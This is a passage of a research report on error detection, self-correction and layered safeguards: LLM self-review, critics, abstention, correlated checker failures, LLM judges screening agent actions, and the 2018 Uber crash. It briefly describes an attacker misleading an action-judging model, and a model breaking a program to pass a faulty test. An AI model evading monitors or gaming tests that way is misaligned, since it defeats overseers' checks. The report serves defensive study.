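The method guarantees a limit on the miss rate for each type of pottery. On the test images, the miss rate exceeded the limit for two of the five types, reaching 73% for one where the limit was 46%. Tyukin and colleagues point out that the network made only 12 and 15 errors on these two types. They had also used the same data to choose the boundary's direction and set the threshold, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

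In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict whether a small language model would get a question wrong, using the model's internal signals before it answered. On medical questions from the collection used for training, a classifier gave a question the model got wrong a higher risk score than one it got right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On other medical collections, the figure was 56%. The classifiers' predictive ability did not transfer between medical and reading-comprehension questions.

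Training on eight medical collections at once raised the figure for a ninth to 63%. Using only 250 of the model's 2,560 internal signals raised it to 69%. The choice of signals made little difference, since 250 picked at random gave 68%.

A detector of that quality might catch half of all errors while flagging a quarter of right answers. If the corrector fixed 70% of the errors caught and, as before, made half of the flagged right answers wrong, it would help only where the model was wrong more than 26% of the time. The model's error rate in this study ranged from 6% on some medical collections to 72% on another. The same corrector would raise accuracy by about 21 points on the hardest collection and lower it by about 10 on the easiest.

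### Changing a model's internal signals

Detecting an error is often easier than fixing it. Some researchers try to fix a model's answer by altering its internal signals while it runs, a method called steering. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this on 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug combination. By their count, the language model Qwen 2.5 7B identified 65 of the hazards, yet a linear classifier using the model's internal signals ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98% of the time.

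The best steering method fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards and turned 4 of 65 correct detections into errors. Another method, tested on a different model, fixed 17 of 85 missed hazards but turned 25 of 47 correct detections into errors, which was no better than random changes.

The gap between detecting and fixing is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Basu and colleagues counted a hazard as recognised only if the answer contained certain keywords, and a refined count raises the 65 to about 105. The 98% may also overstate detection. One physician wrote half of the cases, and 66% of those were hazards. The other half were real patient messages, of which 6% were hazards, so a classifier that could only tell the two sources apart would score 83%. The steering results also leave out the 256 harmless cases, where steering might have caused false alarms.

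Other attempts at steering have had similar results. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports that linear classifiers could detect signs of correctness in six code-writing models, but steering did not reliably improve results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing how to steer. None consistently improved answers, though the tests were small.

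Correction worked better in *MEND* (2026), which studies models that predict how a simulated environment will change. Its method adjusts each part of a prediction in proportion to how suspicious it looks, so sound parts barely change. In two navigation tasks, one adjustment reduced the average error by only 3% and 6% but improved at least 98% of predictions. A corrector that makes small changes can be worth using even if it flags almost everything.

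### Asking a model to review its own answer

A user or a program can also ask a language model to look for mistakes in its own answer and then answer again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this often made answers worse. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of school maths problems at the first attempt, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one review cut GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 38.1%.

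Some earlier studies that reported large gains had used the correct answers to stop the review as soon as the model was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's maths score rose to 97.5%, because the review could no longer change a right answer to a wrong one.

Another reported gain was due to a poor first prompt. In a writing task with set requirements, review raised the score from 53% to 61%. When the researchers put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 82% before review and 75% after it. They also found that, with nine answers each, a simple majority vote scored 88% on the maths problems and debate between copies of a model scored 83%.

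Newer studies have found more mixed results. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models on up to three tasks each. Review lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 model-task combinations, including 20 of the 28 that involved yes-or-no questions about a text. The table shows four examples.

| Model and task | Wrong at first | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy (points) |
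|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 82.6% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, maths | 20.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, yes-or-no questions | 14.2% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no questions | 10.7% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

Both Llama models fixed 35% of their errors, and the smaller one gained a great deal of accuracy. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it had far more right answers to begin with.

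The wording of the request matters too. Zhang tested five instructions with 11 models on the yes-or-no questions, and all five lowered accuracy on average. Instructions that pushed models harder to change their answers spoiled more answers than they fixed.

The type of task also makes a large difference. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that review helped most on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On average, review removed about two thirds of the errors in these puzzles, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Very hard expert questions are difficult both to answer and to check. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed its answers to these questions, it changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.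 The model lost more than a quarter of its original right answers.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, often check their work without being asked. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight of them on maths problems. After a model reached its first answer, more than 90% of its further checks confirmed that answer. The checks raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and made up 17% to 48% of the text the models generated. This kind of review is inefficient but fairly safe, because it rarely changes the answer.

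It is less clear whether stronger models are worse at fixing the errors they do make. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and a stronger DeepSeek model only 16.7%, and suggests that strong models' errors are "deeper". But the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors and corrected five of them, so chance could explain the difference.

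Most of these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, whose rates of fixing and spoiling answers are probably different. The best models also make fewer errors at first, so spoiling even a small share of their correct answers could outweigh the gains from correction.

One remedy is to review only the answers that look doubtful. In Zhang's study, reviewing every answer lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on the yes-or-no questions from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using a learned filter to choose which answers to review raised it to 86.0%. But for another model, reviewing every answer raised accuracy on a reasoning task from 56% to 84%, while the filter left it at 56%. Zhang describes the filter results as exploratory, partly because the records don't show that every filter was tested on separate data.

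### Separate critics and outside checks

A critic is a model that looks for faults in an answer so that another model, or a fresh copy of the same one, can revise it. A critic that hasn't seen the reasoning behind an answer may be less likely to accept it. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper on a system for open mathematical problems, reports that a critic that remembered earlier rounds accepted incomplete versions of one proof seven times, while a critic with no memory of those rounds rejected all seven.

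However, one critic accepted a wrong proof that relied on an unsupported technical claim. On another problem, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, although human referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. A separate critic may also miss the same errors as the first model, especially if both had similar training.

*The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) examines critics that advise automated searches for good machine-learning models. The search keeps its best result so far, so occasional bad advice only wastes a trial. Advice that is consistently wrong in one direction does more damage, because it keeps the search away from good options. The paper recommends testing any critic by comparing searches with and without it on the same budget.

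An outside tool can give a model evidence that it can't get by rereading its own work. Suppose a model writes a program to calculate drug doses. A test runs the program for a 70 kg patient who needs 1.5 mg per kilogram and checks that the result is 105 mg. If the program returns 1,050 mg, the testing software sends the failed case back to the model, which edits the program and runs the tests again. Similarly, a proof checker rejects a mathematical proof if any step doesn't follow from the rules.

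Such tools can reduce the number of errors that correction adds, because the corrector can leave alone any output that passes. If right outputs always pass, *a* is zero and correction can't do net harm. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% when Huang and colleagues used the correct answers, which is roughly what a perfect checker would have allowed on those problems.

Real tools can miss errors or cause them. The dose program could pass every test and still fail for a newborn if no test covered newborns. A proof checker can confirm a proof of the wrong statement if someone mistranslated the original problem. A faulty test can also reject a correct program, and the model may then break the program to pass the test.

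The logic puzzles fall between self-review and an outside check, because the model uses no tool but can test its answer against the puzzle's exact requirements. For many everyday questions, such as whether a letter is tactful or a diagnosis is right, neither the question nor any tool provides such a test.

### Abstaining, handing over and undoing

A system that suspects an error can withhold the answer or pass it to a person instead of replacing it. The table compares these responses for the detector from the start of the section, which catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of correct outputs. It assumes that a reviewer would fix 90% of the flagged errors and introduce errors into 2% of the flagged correct outputs.

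| Response to a flag | Wrong outputs per 10,000 (10% wrong at first) | Wrong outputs per 10,000 (1% wrong at first) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 |
| Automatic correction | 665 | 292 |
| Review by a person | 289 | 38 |
| Withholding the answer | 200 | 20 |

Withholding leaves the fewest wrong answers because it can't create new ones. But users get no answer in 1,250 cases in the first system and 575 in the second, including more than 400 in each where the answer was right. Withholding suits a service that suggests diagnoses to a doctor, who can manage without a suggestion, but it may not suit a car, which has to do something at every moment.

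Language models can abstain by saying they don't know. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers moved one model's abstention rate between 7% and 67% by steering its internal confidence up or down.

Making a model abstain on the right questions is harder. *Dr. No* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, warns that steering every answer towards abstention can reduce accuracy on questions the model could have answered. It proposes steering more strongly when the model's own signals suggest that it should abstain. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a similar filter on three language models, which then abstained on 17 to 29 more of every 100 uncertain errors. But the filter's detector flagged confident errors 21 to 32 percentage points less often than uncertain ones. Abstention therefore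 does least to prevent errors that the model states with confidence, which users are also most likely to believe.

A human reviewer could catch some of the flagged errors and keep most of the right answers, but the table's figures hold only if the reviewer checks each case. In the second system, only 80 of the 575 flagged cases are wrong. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong six times out of seven may start approving answers without looking, as clinicians do with drug alerts, and then all 100 errors would remain. Review is also too slow for some uses, such as correcting a robot arm that is about to drop something.

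A system can also act first and undo the action if it turns out to be wrong. This helps because the result is often better evidence of an error than anything available beforehand. A program that edits a customer database can save a copy, make the change, and restore the copy if the totals no longer match. After a false alarm, the program has to repeat the edit, but it doesn't leave a wrong record.

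Reversing a change works only if the system keeps a record of the earlier state and somebody notices the error before other people or programs rely on the change. Restoring a database won't bring back goods that a warehouse has already shipped because of a wrong entry. Nor can anyone take back a dose that a patient has taken or an email that someone has read.

Designers can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying its final step. A file-management agent can move files to a holding folder for 30 days before deleting them. A bank can hold an unusual payment for an hour while it contacts the customer, although this also delays genuine payments.

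## How much protection does a second safeguard add?

A second safeguard usually adds less protection than its own miss rate suggests, because it tends to miss many of the same errors as the first. This overlap is large between two language models. In a 2026 study of software agents, it was much smaller between a language model and a set of fixed rules, but only where the rules covered the hazards.

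### The multiplication argument

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of errors, and either can stop an error by itself. If their failures are independent, the second misses 10% of the errors that get past the first, so 1% of errors get past both. Each further independent safeguard with the same miss rate divides the joint miss rate by ten again.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain the appeal of stacking safeguards with an example. One technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk, while ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion. But if the ten always fail together, the risk is 10%, the same as with one of them.

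### Why some errors get past both checkers

Safeguards can fail together even if their makers never communicate. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models this mathematically for programs that separate teams write to the same specification, and the model applies equally to checkers. It assumes that some cases are harder than others for everyone.

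The table follows 10,000 errors, of which 2,000 are hard for the first checker to spot. That checker misses 2.5% of the easy errors and 40% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. It could be paired with a second checker that has the same strengths and weaknesses, or with one that works differently and is good at catching the hard errors.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
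| First checker misses | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Similar partner misses, working alone | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| First checker and similar partner both miss | 5 | 320 | 325 |
| Different partner misses, working alone | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |
| First checker and different partner both miss | 24 | 16 | 40 |

Multiplying the two miss rates gives 100 joint misses for either pair. The similar pair has 325, even though neither checker copies the other and their failures are independent within each column. This is because the first checker catches a larger share of the easy errors, so hard errors rise from 20% of the total to 80% of those that reach the second checker. The second checker therefore misses 32.5% of the errors it receives.

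A third similar checker would leave about 128 errors, compared with the 10 expected from multiplying the miss rates. By then nearly all the remaining errors are hard, and each new checker misses about 40% of them. If no checker of this kind could detect certain errors, adding more checkers would not remove them.

In general, let *m*₁(*x*) be the chance that the first checker misses error *x*, and *m*₂(*x*) the chance that the second does. If the checkers fail independently on any particular error, then

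joint miss rate = (average of *m*₁) × (average of *m*₂) + covariance of *m*₁ and *m*₂

The covariance is positive if the same errors tend to be hard for both checkers. For the similar pair it is 2.25 percentage points. Adding that to the 1% from multiplication gives 3.25%. When both checkers have the same pattern of difficulty, the covariance equals the variance of that difficulty, which can't be negative, so the pair can never do better than multiplication predicts. It does worse the more the errors vary in difficulty.

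*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions deliberately developed by different methods. Different methods can make different cases hard, which lowers the chance of a joint failure. The covariance can be negative, as it is for the different pair in the table. In that pair, 0.4% of errors get past both checkers, less than half the share that would get past two independent checkers.

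Researchers often report the correlation between two checkers' misses instead of the covariance. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the joint miss rate as

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are now the overall miss rates and ρ is the correlation. For the similar pair, ρ is only 0.25. A correlation that sounds weak can thus more than triple the number of errors that get through.

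Engineers of physical equipment use a simpler measure, the beta factor. It is the share of one device's failures whose cause also disables the other. If each device fails with probability *p* and the beta factor is β,

joint failure probability ≈ β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

The two shutdown valves described earlier had a β of 10%. With that value, a second device can cut the failure rate by a factor of ten at most, because the first term alone is a tenth of *p*.

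The beta factor fits failures caused by a shared event, such as a power cut or dirt in a pipe. Shared difficulty can make two checkers fail together without any such event. Even with separate power supplies, computers and staff, both could miss the 320 hard errors in the table.

Testing can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, by Popov and Littlewood, examines the trade-off between making each version more reliable and keeping the versions different. For example, if a team tests two checkers on the same 500 cases and fixes every miss, both improve, but the weaknesses that remain in both are in whatever those cases left out.

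### Voting among separately written programs

Multi-version programming, or N-version programming, was an early attempt to get the benefits of multiplying failure probabilities in software. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer.

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran them on a million random inputs. Each program was very reliable, but several failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson concluded that any estimate of a multi-version system's reliability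 must include dependent errors. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 met the original study's entry requirement of 200 correct test cases. The researchers then ran these 48 on a million random inputs and compared all 241 bits of each output with the output of a reference program.

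At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently. Most of those 115 are due to one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the expected number would be about 31.

The main shared mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which two of the 15 conditions in the specification depend on. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains the points, so the program wrongly reports that they don't fit. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' models.

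Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and simulated a majority vote. The average number of failures fell by two thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the average would have been about 0.3, a reduction of more than 99.9%.

Even that improvement depends heavily on the one bad program. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs, including the worst one, failed on the same 419 inputs. The table separates those failures from the rest.

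| | Average per single program | Average per group of three |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| Other failures | 230 | less than 0.1 |
| All failures | 387 | 131 |

Voting almost eliminated failures that occurred in only one program, about nine tenths of which came from the worst program. It did little about the shared mistake. A randomly chosen program had a 37.5% chance of containing it, and there was a 31% chance that at least two of three randomly chosen programs did. Adding voters would have helped because 30 of the 48 programs were right on those inputs, but it would have made the result worse if most programs had shared the mistake.

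The scoring slightly understates how well voting works. A group counts as failing whenever two of its members fail, even if their wrong answers differ. If they differ, a real system would find three different answers and no majority, so it could stop or ask a person. The effect is probably small in this experiment, since programs that make the same geometrical mistake should usually give the same wrong answer.

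Ron and colleagues studied one specification, while *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems and kept the programs that passed three basic tests. On average, 88% of these programs solved their problem completely. Voting among three programs raised the figure to 90%, which was 43% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Voting among five raised it to 91%.

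Groups of programs from a single model achieved 27% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for groups from different models. Changing the programming language helped less than changing the model, and changing the prompt hardly helped. No pair of models did better than the best model alone. The best pair solved 97% of the problems, while one of its members solved 98% alone. If one member is much better than the rest, a vote can overrule it even when it is right.

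### Checks on the actions of software agents

A software agent with access to a company's systems can delete a database with one command, so developers often check each proposed action before it runs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how well such checks combine, using 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

One check was a layer of 174 rules that each searched the action's text for a pattern. The others were LLM judges, which read the action and returned a verdict of allow, warn, block or review. A warning counted as a miss because the action would still have gone ahead. The table covers the rules and three judges from Anthropic's Claude family, and it counts "review" as a catch.

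| Pair | Misses of each alone | Joint misses predicted by multiplication | Actual joint misses | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.7% | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% | 1.21 |
| Rules and Haiku | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
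| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4% and 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.13 |

When Haiku missed a dangerous action, Opus also missed it about half the time. The rules missed about one in eight of the actions Opus missed, which is close to their miss rate on all dangerous actions.

The last column is Yang's measure of how many independent checks a pair is worth. If *J* is the joint miss rate and *g* = √(*m*₁*m*₂) is the typical miss rate of the two checks,

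equivalent layers = ln *J* / ln *g*

For Haiku and Opus, this measure is ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 = 1.32, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and Opus, it is ln 0.0125 / ln 0.1188 = 2.06, or two full layers. If one check misses only cases that the other also misses, the measure falls to 1 when the checks are equally accurate and stays somewhat above 1 when they are not.

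The result for the rules and Opus is based on seven cases that both missed. The 95% interval for their joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, which is consistent with either independent misses or a moderate overlap. Yang found no clear sign that the rules and the judges fail together, but a planned test of whether they fail independently was inconclusive.

How a study counts "review" can also change the result. A fourth judge, GPT-5.5, marked 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. Its miss rate across all 560 was 1.4% counting review as a catch and 9.8% counting it as a miss. Counting review as a catch makes sense only if a person will look at the action. When Yang counted every review as a miss, pairs of judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09.

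### How far the result for rules extends

Of the 560 dangerous actions, 473 came from two collections that the developers had used to improve the rules. They had tuned the rules on the first collection and added a rule whenever a case in the second showed that one was missing. Going back to the older rules changed the equivalent-layer figures for the second collection only slightly, but the hazards were still of familiar kinds.

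The remaining 87 dangerous actions involved areas the default rules were not written for, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains. The rules missed 52.9% of them. The published figures imply that Haiku missed four of the 87, two of which the rules caught, and that Opus missed one, which the rules also missed. These numbers are too small to show whether the models and the rules failed independently.

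Even if the rules, which miss 52.9% of actions, failed independently of Opus, both would miss 5.6% of actions, slightly more than Haiku and Opus both miss. A different kind of check adds much protection only if it also works reasonably well on the hazards in question.

Yang also ran the checks on risky computer scripts collected by another team. Every check missed most of them, and the pairs that included the rules were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Those pairs still overlapped less than the pairs of judges.

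None of these tests included an attacker who adapts. Someone who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them and add text to it that misleads the judge. Such an attacker is a common cause of failure because they deliberately look for actions that both checks miss. Two equivalent layers in Yang's test could protect far less against this kind of attacker.

The study also shows why a safeguard's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds. An extra set of cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses by about 20%. But when added to any group of three judges, those rules caught nothing that the existing rules and judges had missed. On the outside collection, all four judges had already caught every additional dangerous action that the new rules blocked.

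### Errors that language models share

In Yang's test, pairing a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek with one of the American models helped about as little as pairing two Claude models. Larger studies also find that language models from different companies share many errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models that shared a company or architecture, and between more accurate models.

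Random choice is a low baseline, because writers of multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting. People answering independently would also agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time. The study also looks only at questions that both models got wrong, so its main figure doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Even so, the agreement matters when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself.

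Using models from different families reduces the correlation between their errors, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to judge whether claims were true from the internal signals of 15 models. With one type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.36 for pairs in the same family to 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

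The correlation formula helps to explain why. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.36. Together they miss 4.2% of errors. Replacing one with an equally good checker from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, cuts this to 3.3%. But if the replacement misses 15% of errors, the pair misses 4.3%, because the higher miss rate cancels the benefit of the lower correlation.

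A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model chooses from a fixed list of answers and reports a probability for each, without writing out any reasoning. They had all the judges score material such as essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers, and compared the scores with human ratings.

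They then compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors with the verdicts of three LLM judges on the same items. The judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

These percentages probably exaggerate how much two safeguards would overlap on clear-cut errors, because the researchers selected the most confident errors and some may not be errors at all. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 items, and they disagreed about 62 of those. But across all of Jev's errors, not just the selected ones, LLM judges repeated its answer more often than expected in all seven groups of material scored on a scale, by 19 to 34 percentage points in six of them.

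The shared errors limited the benefit of combining the two kinds of judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which a decision model handles the items it is confident about and passes the rest to an LLM judge. This system can be more accurate than the LLM judge alone only if the decision model keeps some items that it gets right and the LLM judge would get wrong. With the cheaper LLM judges, the best combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold in hindsight. But on most of the material, the system could match the best LLM judge at less than half the cost.

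### Shared difficulty or shared training?

Two models may miss the same error because they learned the same habits from similar training data, or because the error is hard for any checker to find. If training is the problem, a model trained on different data might catch what the first one misses. If the text doesn't contain the information needed, every checker that reads only that text will struggle, and the second safeguard needs another source of evidence. For instance, it could run a suspicious script on an isolated computer and watch what happens.

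The 1986 experiment shows that programs can fail together without shared training data, since students wrote them. But the students may have had similar educations, so the result doesn't show that the difficulty of the task alone caused the shared failures.

Yang tried to measure the effect of difficulty by grouping dangerous actions according to how many other checks had missed them. Difficulty measured this way accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which other checks were used and whether a review counted as a miss. Two or three other checks give only a crude measure of difficulty, so the unexplained part isn't evidence of shared training. Yang also tested whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, were a shared blind spot, but the two judges missed these together less often than other commands.

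Comparisons that use the same problems provide better evidence that a model's origins matter. Nogueira and colleagues found that groups from different models gained more from voting. Problem difficulty can't easily explain this, because both kinds of group faced the same contest problems. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agree more on wrong answers, which also suggests that origins matter.

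There is less evidence that models share errors because they memorised the same solutions. Nogueira and colleagues argue that memorisation should have made the strongest models fail most alike, and they found the opposite. When they inspected failures by hand, they found faulty reasoning and slow methods, not copied answers. Their result for the strongest models seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more errors. But Kim and colleagues measured whether two models chose the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests more often than chance.

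Faulty or ambiguous answer keys can also make errors appear shared. If a human rating is wrong, every accurate judge will appear to make the same error. In the repeated interceptor experiment, two programs disagreed with the reference program on about ten inputs because the specification didn't make clear how to compare certain angles.

Two safeguards probably miss the same cases both because some cases are hard to catch and because the safeguards share origins. How hard a case is also depends on the checker. A dangerous command buried in a long, plausible script may fool two language models that judge the script's purpose, while a rule that searches for that command finds it. The rule may miss a harmful action written in ordinary words that the models would catch. This would explain why the rules complemented the judges in Yang's test when another company's model did not.

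### Choosing and testing a second safeguard

Other combinations in this report also show that adding a different method can help, though the gain varies. The three runway monitors together let through errors on 10.5% of images, close to the 10.0% expected if they missed errors independently. In the French prescription test, combining rules with machine learning reduced the miss rate only modestly.

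A second safeguard also raises its own false alarms. The detector in the hospital example at the start of this report catches 90 of 100 wrong orders and raises 495 false alarms, or 5.5 for each error caught. Suppose the hospital adds a second detector with the same miss rate and false alarm rate, and lets either one stop an order. If their misses overlap like those of the similar pair in the first table, the second detector catches about 7 of the 10 remaining errors. If its false alarms are independent of the first detector's, it adds about 470, or about 70 for each extra error caught.

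The hospital could instead stop an order only when both detectors flag it. Compared with using one detector alone, this would cut false alarms from 495 to about 25, but it would also catch fewer errors, only about 83.

To find out what a second safeguard adds, a team has to run both on the same known errors and count how many get past both. Measuring each one separately and multiplying the miss rates takes much less testing. If two safeguards each miss 1% of errors, a test on a few thousand errors can confirm those rates reasonably well. Multiplying them gives an estimate that 1 error in 10,000 gets past both. To support that figure directly, with 95% confidence, the team would need to test both safeguards on about 30,000 known errors, with none getting past both.

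The most critical systems must fail so rarely that no practical test could confirm they meet the requirement. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at extremely low failure rates, and that the theoretical arguments are too weak for engineers to take independence for granted.

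Organisational separation can't replace testing whether two safeguards miss the same mistakes. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) points out that a widely used standard for checking software defines independence in technical, managerial and financial terms. Two companies could meet all three requirements and still use the same language model, one to write code and the other to review it. Ghanem proposes comparing how often the reviewer misses the code-writing model's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes planted independently. If it misses 30% of the code-writing model's mistakes and 10% of the planted ones, three times as many flaws get through as independence would predict.

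The same comparison works for human reviewers. Ghanem notes that people who see a machine's verdict before forming their own opinion are no longer independent of it. A hospital could test for this by showing some radiologists the software's answer first and others only the image, then comparing how many of the software's mistakes each group catches.

A team also has to repeat the test when either safeguard changes, and it may not be told about the change. In Yang's study, an older version of Opus answered 50 of the 112 batches of requests sent to the newer version. In 36 of those 50 batches, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each response.

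## How did layered safeguards fail in real accidents?

Each of the four systems below had several safeguards, but few of them could have stopped the harm once something went wrong. Companies had switched some off, several relied on the same faulty input, and others gave warnings that nobody was assigned to read. Often the only safeguard left was a person who had too little time to work out what was happening.

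### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

The Uber car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's path. It predicted a collision only 1.2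 seconds before impact.

Even then, the car didn't brake hard. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so the software waited one second after detecting an emergency. This gave it time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but it didn't alert her during that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gently. It did so 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

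| Safeguard | What it did | Why it didn't prevent the death |
|---|---|---|
| Perception software | Detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact | It lost the woman's track whenever her label changed |
| Uber's emergency braking | Waited a second, then began a gentle slowdown | Its design ruled out hard braking just to soften a crash |
| Volvo's factory-fitted braking | Nothing | It was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving |
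| Safety driver | Steered 0.02 seconds before impact | She had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone |
| Second operator | Nothing | Uber had cut the crew to one about five months earlier |
| Camera facing the driver | Recorded her looking away | Supervisors rarely watched the videos |

Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough to prevent the collision. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within that limit as soon as the software predicted the collision would have reduced the impact speed to 30–35 mph, or to 20–25 mph with the higher limit that Uber adopted after the crash.

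Volvo's automatic braking system would probably have done better. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, and with the system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre also tested a standard car on a track, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Uber had disabled the system because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which command took priority.

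The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. But people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had evidence of the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use, even though it seldom checked.

### Knight Capital

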